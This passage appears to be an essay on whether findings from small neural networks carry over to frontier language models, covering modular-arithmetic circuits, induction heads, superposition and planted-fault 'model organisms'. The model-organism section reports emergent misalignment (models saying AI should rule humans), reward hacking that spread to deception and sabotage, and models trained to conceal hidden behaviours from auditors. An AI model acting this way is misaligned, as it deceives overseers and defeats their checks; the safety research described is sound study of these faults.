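The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. A second circle with 150° between successive numbers helps, because the neighbours score −0.87 on it. When the scores from both circles are added, the correct answer gets 2, its neighbours get 0 and no wrong answer gets more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network combined five circles, each with its own frequency. When they removed those five frequencies, its accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, its performance improved slightly.

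In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a small change in design can lead a network to learn a different method. They trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59, and fixed the attention in some of them so that both numbers always got equal weight. These networks still put the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, which sits at 30°. The average of their points lies in the direction of 15°, half that angle, and so does the average for 11 and 2, which also add up to 1. All pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to recognise the line, much like finding a slice of pizza.

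Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. The networks reduced these errors by using several circles. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of pairs, and three circles together gave it for 91%.

Zhong and colleagues think the design matters because the clock method has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. As they strengthened the attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method. But the clock was one of many solutions even among small networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was lower with two to four layers.

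The clock and the pizza differ in detail, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. Networks of other designs can also learn trigonometric addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a network that generates images of the answers.

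Researchers can also miss a mechanism by looking for it in the wrong form. Networks that multiply with remainders had seemed to use a messier method than networks that add with remainders. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabels each number by the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it, and finds that the multiplying networks perform ordinary clock addition on these powers. For example, on division by 7, 3² leaves remainder 2 and 3⁴ leaves remainder 4. Adding the powers gives 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1, the same as 2 × 4.

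### How language models add

The last digit of a sum is its remainder after division by 10, so remainders can help a language model add, even though it rarely needs remainders after division by 113. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters as they added numbers below 100. All three represented a number on a kind of helix, made up of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line that tracked the number's size.

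To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark copied the internal state for a number from one sum into another. This raised the score of the first sum's answer by up to 8.3 points. Inserting only the part that the helix describes raised it by 7.2. They also traced the calculation through one model, GPT-J. Some of its attention heads, the parts that copy information between positions in the text, bring the two numbers together. Later layers build a helix for the sum and turn it into an answer.

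They concluded that the models use the clock method. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, which is where the clock and pizza methods differ. Circles alone are weak evidence of a shared method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic number representations across language models, but whether a model could easily use them to tell remainders apart depended on its data, design and training.

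Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran a closer test with questions such as "what month is six months after August?", which require addition modulo 12. Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Language models were already known to arrange the months in a circle, and the small networks suggest that a model would rotate around that circle instead.

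The evidence is strong because Feucht and colleagues could swap internal states between month questions and ordinary sums. When they inserted the state from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the state from a question about six months after August into an ordinary sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. The model often failed to convert the sum into a month. In tests on the month questions it got wrong, it had still computed the correct sum 63% of the time.

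Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in one layer, 0.2% of that layer's total, which the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Turning these units off cut its accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. The units form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but no group has a period of 12. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the units take one number through one set of weights and the other number through another set, then multiply the results. The clock method needs this kind of operation, but on plain sums the units mixed the two inputs. The researchers studied only this model and did not work out how it converts a sum of 14 into February.

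A larger model also handles the last digit separately. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The study also found a parallel pathway that estimates the answer's rough size. The last-digit component looks more like part of a table of memorised cases than a rotation, although a table of last digits and a circle with period 10 can give identical answers. Anthropic's researchers caution elsewhere in the study that their method may miss some of the model's calculations.

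Language models therefore use an altered form of trigonometric addition. Like the small networks, they represent numbers periodically, but with periods that suit decimal notation, and they also represent the numbers' size. Long sums also require carrying digits, which addition on a circle doesn't. *Close enough?* (2026) cites research in which wrong answers to ten-digit sums were often off by one because noise had disturbed a carry.

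### Induction heads

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found a copying mechanism in two-layer, attention-only transformers. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace, and later the word "Ada" appears again. A head in the first layer has marked each word with the word before it, so "Lovelace" carries the mark "Ada". At the new "Ada", a head in the second layer attends to the word with that mark and makes the network more likely to predict "Lovelace" next. Elhage and colleagues called the second head an induction head. It needs the first head's output, so a one-layer network can't copy in this way.

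The mechanism doesn't require the model to have seen the name in training, and it works on random sequences too. Catherine Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the mechanism might account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use what is in its prompt. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, they found that induction heads formed early in training, at about the time the models became much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small attention-only models reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later reported that the loss in small transformers also dropped suddenly as the heads formed.

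Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. But most people use the term to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as pairs of words and their opposites. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this ability directly by giving 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ten examples of a task and a new case to solve.

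One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, in 12 language models. It identified function-vector heads by recording each head's average output on correct examples of a task, then checking whether inserting that output helped the model answer correctly when the answers in the examples were scrambled. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both roles, and in seven of the models none did. But heads that scored high for one role also tended to score fairly high for the other.

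This overlap had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, the models did worse on the tasks. When they spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as after losing the same number of random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still made performance much worse.

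By Olsson's measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models, so the 2022 result was at least partly right. The mechanism carried over almost unchanged from two-layer networks to models with billions of parameters, but the explanation of how models learn from examples did not. Findings about fruit fly genes similarly held for other animals in some respects but not others.

In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads were about equally important for learning from examples. Function-vector heads became relatively more important as models grew, so a study of only the smallest model would have missed the difference. Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but never the reverse. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex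 one. If so, induction heads could be important for developing the ability even though a trained model can do without them, and removing heads after training would not reveal this.

### More features than dimensions

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation, called superposition, and tested it on tiny networks. The networks had 2 to 40 neurons, according to The Transmitter's *Not playing around*. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list.

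Suppose a network has two dimensions to record which of five features are present. It can give each feature an arrow, spaced 72° apart, and add the arrows of the features present. To read off a feature, it measures how far this total extends along that feature's arrow. If only one feature is present, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only the correct feature.

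The scheme can fail when several features are present. If two features that aren't neighbours are both present, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62, so the network would report the absent feature instead of the two present ones. Two or more features occur together on only about one input in a thousand if each is independently present 1% of the time, but on 81% of inputs if each is present half the time. Accordingly, the trained networks stored only the two most important features when features were common, and stored all five in a pentagon when features were rare.

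If language models do the same, a researcher should look for features in directions that combine many units. In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they trained on a language model's internal states. In a simple version, it turns a state x into a much longer list f and then tries to rebuild x:

f = max(0, Ax + b), x̂ = Df + d

Training adjusts the tables of weights A and D and the constants b and d to minimise

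|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises large entries in f, so most entries end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of D is the direction of one candidate feature.

Anthropic first studied a one-layer transformer and found features that respond to inputs such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. In 2024 it applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted up to 34 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, and when researchers amplified it, the model began to output claims that it was the bridge.

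### Disappointing tests

These examples showed that some features were meaningful, but not that sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to detect known properties of text in 113 datasets, including sets with few or mislabelled examples, where a good list of features ought to help most. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over standard methods. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, a simple linear classifier trained on the model's internal states did better than sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

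Another problem is that the features depend partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting weights, and in one case only about 30% of the features matched. If the method recovered the features the model uses, the sets of features should have been much more alike.

These results don't refute superposition, because a language model may store more features than it has dimensions even if autoencoders separate them badly. The method also relies on each feature having its own direction, which doesn't fit well with the circles of months and numbers, whose meaning depends on how several directions combine. The tests mostly measured how well autoencoders find things that researchers already know to look for. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding unexpected things, and Anthropic used a related tool in its study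 of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

There is better evidence that superposition itself carries over. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used a version of the tiny networks to explain why larger language models have a lower loss. If a network packs many features into m dimensions in roughly random directions, the average squared overlap between two of these directions is 1/m. The loss from interference between features should then halve when m doubles. They found this in small networks that stored far more features than they had dimensions, for many distributions of feature frequencies.

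They then examined four families of open language models. The directions representing different words overlapped about as much as the theory predicts, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell roughly as 1/m^0.9. This is encouraging, particularly because they checked the overlaps as well as the loss. But larger models in a family usually have more layers too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. A match on one exponent can also be a coincidence, as it was for superfluid helium and the two-dimensional Ising model.

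### A method tested on one neuron

Interpretability researchers often silence part of a network to find out what that part does, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain lesions. The Transmitter describes a study in which a network with a single hidden neuron was enough to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives misleading results. The researchers proposed silencing different combinations of parts instead, and later used this method on a model with 56 billion parameters.

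To see why combinations matter, suppose either of two connections can carry a signal. Removing one has no effect while the other is intact, so a researcher who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters. Removing both stops the signal. A fairer estimate averages the effect of removing a connection when the other is present, which is zero, and when the other is already gone, which is total. Each connection then gets half the credit. Thirty parts have more than a billion combinations, so researchers can test only a sample in a large model.

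The one-neuron network was useful whether or not the large model works the same way, because the researchers knew how the small network worked and could tell when a method gave the wrong answer. A method that fails there is unlikely to be reliable on a large model, although one that succeeds there may still fail at scale. Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into its periodic parts, has also carried over from small networks to large ones. Nanda and colleagues used it to find the clock in a one-layer network, and Feucht and colleagues used it to show that Llama adds months without a 12-month clock.

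## Language models built to show a fault: the “model organisms” of AI safety

People who look for hidden faults in language models rarely know in advance which faults are there, unlike the researchers with the one-neuron network, who knew the right answer. If a method finds nothing wrong with an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot may be sound or the method may have missed something. Researchers therefore train some models to have a particular fault, and they have called these models "model organisms" since 2023. Biologists would call most of them disease models. As with disease models in biology, the planted fault may not resemble one that arises on its own.

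### What the borrowed name covers

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed the name in *Model organisms of misalignment* (2023). A misaligned model acts on aims its developers did not want it to have. According to Arcadia Alignment's research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), Hubinger's group wanted to use such models to test remedies and to understand the fault itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a practical reason for planting faults. When misalignment arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about the model and can't easily rule out other causes.

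Biologists distinguish model organisms, such as the ordinary laboratory mouse, from disease models and from knockouts, which are animals with one gene disabled so that researchers can learn what it normally does. Language models fall into similar groups. Google's Gemma models are model organisms in roughly the biological sense, because they went through ordinary training and many outside researchers study them closely. A model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests is like a knockout, and one that researchers have trained to flatter its users is like a disease model. With a knockout, researchers change one step of training and see what follows, which can reveal a cause. To build a disease model, they use whatever training produces the fault, so they learn little about how the fault would arise by itself.

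Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) sorts these models mainly by purpose. "Worst-case" models make a problem as hard as possible to test a safety method. "Natural" models show how a fault could emerge from realistic training. "Constructed" models have the fault trained in directly, so that researchers can see how such a model behaves. One commenter objected that worst-case and constructed models both come from training for the fault directly. Another replied that, of the two, only the worst-case model has to be harder to deal with than the real thing, and only the constructed model has to be realistic. A third wanted to add knockouts and rename constructed models "trait models".

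### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, for example saying that AI should rule over humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a class on security.

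Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues wanted a version that was easier to study. After training on insecure code, an open model with 32 billion parameters had given misaligned answers only about 6% of the time, and many of its answers were incoherent. They instead used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports as training data. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, about 99% were coherent, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates for models trained on these three subjects. On 168 questions about other subjects, with eight answers to each, the misaligned share was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial one and 27.3% for the sports one.

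These results suggest that a small model is an adequate stand-in for a large one, but that depends on the training data. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) found that insecure code had only a weak effect on a model with 4 billion parameters, and used one with 20 billion instead. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the effect was almost absent at 14 billion parameters and strong at 32 billion. A researcher with only small models and that training data would have concluded that emergent misalignment does not happen.

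The way the model is fine-tuned matters too. Researchers often leave a table of weights W as it is and train a correction to it,

W_new = W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. In the 32-billion-parameter model, raising r from 1 to 64 reduced the misaligned share of coherent prose answers from 15.8% to 3.1%. Turner's group, however, had found emergent misalignment even when they retrained all the weights.

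*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but varied across questions, and that they could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal states before fine-tuning. An average misalignment rate may therefore depend as much on the questions chosen as on the model.

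Training a model on bad medical advice can also make it misaligned outside medicine. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that a model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for behaving differently from the original model. General misalignment achieved a lower loss and was more robust when they disturbed the model, which may explain why training favors it. If this is true of training in general, it is a reason to expect general misalignment outside these experiments.

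### A fault from more realistic training

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for instance by making a program look as if it passes its tests. They gave a model documents about reward hacking and then trained it by trial and error on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. This was closer to what companies do than deliberately training a chatbot on bad medical advice. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage work in unrelated tests. Further safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it remained misaligned on some longer tasks that it carried out on its own.

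The researchers largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, even though it kept using them. As in Betley's result with the security class, the same behaviour did less harm to the rest of the model when the context made it legitimate. The two studies are not fully independent tests, since both began with faults in code, but their training differed a great deal, so their agreement is some of the better evidence that a result from a planted fault can carry over.

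### Traces of the training

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that planted faults can be unrealistically easy to detect. They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some of Turner's. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random passages from the web and calculated

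δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

where hⱼ is the internal state at the j-th position in the text. They used only the first five positions. The passages had nothing to do with the planted fault, yet δ often pointed to it. When they translated δ into words for a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks" and "investments". When they added δ to the model's internal states and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

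They then had GPT-5 investigate the models. With the traces and five questions, it identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of them. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every training example has the same subject, so a constant bias towards that subject can lower a model's loss. When the researchers removed this bias, all three models they tested did worse on the training data, and two did better on unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A method that finds a planted fault may therefore have found only the subject of the training data, much as a drug could lengthen the lives of some ALS mice by treating their gut.

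### Mixing in ordinary data

Minder and colleagues suggested diluting the training data with unrelated text. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the investigator generally failed. But in one small Llama model, the dilution also weakened the planted false beliefs.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the remedy of adding unrelated training data on a wider range of models. They used seven methods to train 61 models of about a billion parameters each to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk is easier to find. One of their detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions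 about another model's internal states. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data reduced the oracle's accuracy in two, increased it in two and made little difference in four. Minder's group had tested the remedy only on models trained on documents about false facts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Two other changes made the quirks harder for the oracle to identify. Szablewski and colleagues reran one stage of the ordinary training of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, after altering some of the data to fit the quirk. The oracle usually did worse on these quirks than on quirks added afterwards. They also trained new models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. But a quirk that is harder to identify is not necessarily more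 natural, and nobody has shown that training on another model's answers imitates how real faults arise.

Dilution can also introduce new oddities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, gave a medical question-answering model biases, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women. Mixing in general chat data made its written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. One set of chat data, for example, raised the share of answers that reasoned in bullet points from 1.5% to 11.1%. They recommend blending the trained weights with the original ones instead:

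W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained

In one model, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 barely changed how often the bias appeared, but it moved medical accuracy and reasoning style back towards those of the original model.

### Testing the detectors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of detection tools in *AuditBench*. They gave versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from admitting it, which made 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

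With conversation alone, a guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that examine a model's internal states raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest kind, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the hardest. A benchmark with only the easiest models would have made these tools look generally useful. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of model because nobody knows which is most like a future frontier model.

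Ward lists AuditBench among the worst-case models, so a method that succeeds there should also succeed on a real fault, unless the planted fault leaves clues that a real one would not. Arcadia Alignment found such clues in smaller versions of the AuditBench models, which had learned their behaviours from documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 texts these models produced, 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of those texts, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt.

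An AuditBench author replied that the team had hardly used the smaller versions and that its main results came from Llama. Another commenter thought most of Arcadia Alignment's evidence of general damage was weak, because a model trained to flatter people or write poetically can be expected to follow instructions less exactly. This objection seems right for some of the benchmark scores, but the same commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were too obvious for a hard test of detection.

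Damage from training can also hide a fault. Wang and colleagues describe a model trained to answer only yes or no. It gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so questioning it revealed little. Across 19 of Szablewski's models, those that had kept more general knowledge tended to have quirks that were easier to read from their internal states. In the medical models, the direction of this relationship depended on the bias. These are only correlations, but they mean we can't correct for unrealistic models simply by assuming that real faults are harder to find.

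A more direct check would be to test the same tools on faults that emerge from realistic training, as in Anthropic's study. An AI company can rerun its own training and change one step at a time to see how a fault arises, which biologists can't do with evolution to study a disease. Outside researchers can do this with open models such as OLMo, but for frontier models they would need the company's data and a lot of computing power.

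## Small networks or frontier models: what the precedents imply

Researchers who want to understand frontier models can work toy-first, starting from small networks and adding complexity, or frontier-first, starting from the most capable models available. Many have no choice, because companies keep the parameters of their best models private. For researchers who can study either, the precedents from biology and physics suggest that the better choice depends on what they want to know.

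### The record in one table

| Stand-in and target | Reason to expect a match | What carried over | What did not | How researchers found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* for animals | Common descent | DNA copying, the genetic code | The operon as the usual way to control genes | Isolating genes from animals and their viruses |
| Fly and worm for other animals | Common descent | Genes for body parts and cell death | *Bicoid*, the worm method of silencing genes | Searching other species, trying the method on mammalian cells |
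| Mouse for patients | Common descent, similar disease | CTLA-4's restraint of T cells | Most treatments | Human trials, repeating the mouse experiments |
| Human tissue for patients | Human cells | Liver damage from fialuridine | Reactions that need the rest of the body | Comparison with known harm to patients |
| Hydrogen for larger atoms | Same equation | Shapes of orbitals | Order in which orbitals fill | Measurement and calculation |
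| Ising model for fluids | Universality | Critical exponents | Transition temperatures | Measurement |
| Mean-field theory for magnets and fluids | Averaging over many particles | The kind of transition | Critical exponents | Measurement, an exact solution |
| Solvable networks for ordinary ones | Same training rule | Order of learning, scaling of learning rates | How fast errors fall with more data | Training ordinary networks |
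| Small trained networks for language models | Same training rule and design | Induction heads, circles of numbers | The account of how models learn from examples | Removing and swapping parts of language models |
| Planted faults for natural ones | Same model, different training | Spread of misalignment from a narrow fault | Ease of detection | Planting the same fault in several ways |

We can't use the table to estimate how often stand-ins work, because people remember the successful ones, but we can use it to compare kinds of result. In biology and in trained networks, a part or mechanism found in the stand-in often appeared in the target too, even when the target used it for something else. Exact numbers carried over mainly in physics, where a theory explained which numbers should match. Researchers usually discovered a failure by examining the target, although physicists could sometimes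 calculate in advance where an approximation would fail.

### Which grounds small networks have

Common descent applies to some neural networks. Developers often fine-tune several models from one original, and these inherit most of its internal mechanisms. A small research network and a frontier model usually share no ancestor, but they are built in similar ways. Developers train both with gradient descent or a close variant, most language models of any size are transformers, and a researcher can train the small one on similar text. Hydrogen was a useful model for a similar reason, since the same equation applied to it and to larger atoms.

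However, physicists could also calculate the effect that hydrogen leaves out, the repulsion between electrons, by adding a term to the equation. A large network can be trained by the same rule as a small one, but it has more parameters, more data and often further stages of training, and nobody can calculate in general how these change what it learns.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes an idea that could fill this gap, the "Discretization Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a finite network approximates an infinite one, and the error shrinks as the network grows, much as a simulation of airflow becomes more accurate when the air is divided into a finer grid. Nobody has stated the idea precisely or proved it. It would be false if being small gave networks some general benefit that they could not get in any other way. If it is true, it partly favours large networks,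 because they would be closer to the ideal system that the theory describes. According to the paper, the theory will probably break down for many small or handcrafted networks, which are often the easiest to analyse.

Universality would be a stronger justification, but neural networks mostly lack the features that make it work in physics. Roberts counts the interactions a theory would have to specify. N spins have about 2^N possible interactions if any group can interact, but only about Nd if interactions are limited to neighbours on a d-dimensional lattice. For 100 spins on a square lattice, that limit reduces the number from about 10³⁰ to 200, and if every pair of neighbours interacts in the same way, one number J describes them all. The renormalization group relies on this structure when it averages over blocks of neighbouring spins. In a typical transformer layer, each unit takes input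 from every unit in the previous layer, with a separate weight for each connection, so there are no obvious neighbours to average over.

Some experimental evidence points to universality in networks. Image generators with different designs have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal states of language models become more similar to those of vision models as the language models improve. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* warns that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Nobody has a list of features to check in networks like the one physicists use to assign a fluid to a universality class.

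A feature found in both small and large networks may take a different form in the large ones. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah says that every vision network he studied had units that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture. In some of the largest networks, these units seemed to split into several more specialised detectors. A researcher looking in a large network for an exact copy of the small network's detector might conclude that it was missing.

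Hardalupas suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that neural networks are less like model organisms than like "Krogh organisms". The physiologist August Krogh wrote in 1929 that many problems are easiest to study in some particular animal. The squid, with its giant nerve fibre, is an example. Hardalupas was discussing networks as stand-ins for minds, but the description also suits a two-layer transformer, which is convenient for studying induction heads but may be poor for studying anything else. The philosopher Lorenzo Sartori similarly argues that a model's accuracy needs justifying case by case. Past successes give some reason to trust a model's next result, but that result still needs to be checked.

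### The case for starting small

The strongest argument for small networks is that researchers can know exactly how they work, which made the one-neuron network a good test of methods. Researchers can also change one thing at a time in a small network and repeat the experiment hundreds of times.

The Transmitter argues that a model should not be much more complicated than the task. Its example is Centaur, a language model with over 70 billion parameters, trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur has about ten million times as many parameters as a roundworm has connections between neurons, yet networks with one to four neurons can do many tasks of this kind. This is a good objection to using Centaur to explain how people do one simple task, but it is less persuasive against Centaur's main purpose of predicting behaviour across many different experiments with a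 single model.

Small models can also be useful without representing anything accurately. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024), in *Milking a spherical cow*, observe that neuroscientists tend to emphasise models grounded in data, although models have many other roles in science. One is to show that something is possible, as the tiny networks did for superposition. That gave researchers a reason to look for superposition in language models.

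Some machine learning techniques also worked on a small problem first. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) calls MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the field's fruit fly. Convolutional networks, which became standard for images, and the training algorithm Adam both began as MNIST experiments. But these examples include only techniques that survived. To judge whether success on MNIST predicts success on larger problems, we would also need to know how many techniques worked on MNIST and then failed.

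In one such case, Greydanus used MNIST-1D, a smaller artificial dataset he had made, to train the nonlinear function inside a network's units. The learned function clearly beat the standard ones on MNIST-1D but was only average on MNIST and on a set of small photographs. He suspects that repeating the process on larger networks would improve it. MNIST, though, is so easy that it doesn't show which methods are better. A linear model gets 94% of the digits right and better designs all get over 99%, whereas on MNIST-1D a linear model gets 32%, a simple nonlinear network 68% and a convolutional one 94%.

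*The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* argues from history that machine learning needs equivalents of Gregor Mendel's peas and the mice in which Judah Folkman studied cancer, because simple systems reveal causes that complexity would otherwise hide. It concedes that many treatments which work in mice fail in people.

In both examples, some results from the simple system did not carry over. Mendel later crossed hawkweeds and did not find the ratios he had seen in peas, because hawkweeds mostly make seeds without fertilisation. Two proteins that shrank tumours dramatically in Folkman's mice did little for patients in early trials. But his general idea that tumours need new blood vessels to grow did carry over, and in 2004 American regulators approved the first cancer drug designed to block the growth of those vessels.

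*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that a theory can be useful for one part of the problem long before anyone can explain the whole. This is its reply to sceptics who say that the networks theorists understand are far too primitive to explain a large language model. The rule for transferring learning rates is a good example. The reply works when researchers can study the question separately from everything else the large model does, which is much easier for a learning rate than for a tendency to deceive.

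### The case for starting with frontier models

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), argues that increases in scale have repeatedly produced qualitative changes in AI. For example, simpler algorithms usually outperform neural networks when data and computing power are limited, but neural networks do far better with enough of both. A researcher who compared methods at the scale available in 1990 could have measured everything correctly and still rejected the method that eventually did best. Much of the specialised work on machine translation later became obsolete for this reason.

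Researchers who start with toy models therefore risk learning a lot about a system that nobody will use. But in *More Is Different for AI*, a summary of the series, Steinhardt says that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far. Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network err, support this. Researchers described them in image networks in 2013, and much larger models since then have also been vulnerable to them.

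*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) makes a different objection, that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have given little insight into AI behaviour because the work rests on a flawed assumption about how people understand complex systems. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that people understand them from the top down, much as meteorologists study fronts and storms without following individual molecules. Part of their evidence is a change in Google DeepMind's research priorities. The newsletter version says that DeepMind gave mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority, while the AI Frontiers version says this only of sparse autoencoders, one of the field's many tools.

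The argument against explaining a network part by part applies at any size, so it does not favour large networks over small ones. Theorists who start from solvable networks often agree with the top-down approach, since they too try to predict totals and averages such as the loss. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks the dismissals of interpretability have come at an odd time, because the number of successes is rising fast.

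In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a frontier-first approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda had earlier worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. His team now wanted to work directly on safety problems in capable models, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. A method that helps with such a task is useful even if nobody fully understands the model.

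Leo Gao of OpenAI replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding was still worth pursuing, partly because such understanding is more likely to hold for future models. His group had trained small transformers with most weights set to zero and found that the parts responsible for simple tasks were compact enough to follow, but it had not yet managed this for large models. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* described interpretability as split between an ambitious camp and a pragmatic one. Some people expect AI to solve the problem for us, but the paper argues that humans will still have to oversee AI systems and will need a theory they can understand.

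The pragmatic approach avoids extrapolating from a small network to a large one, but it still relies on stand-ins. Researchers who study today's frontier model usually hope to learn about the next one, which may have new abilities and be trained in a different way. The tasks that measure progress also stand in for the real problem, just as planted faults stand in for natural ones. These researchers have the advantage of extrapolating less far than those who start with small networks, but they know less about the system they start from.

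### Do some abilities appear only at scale?

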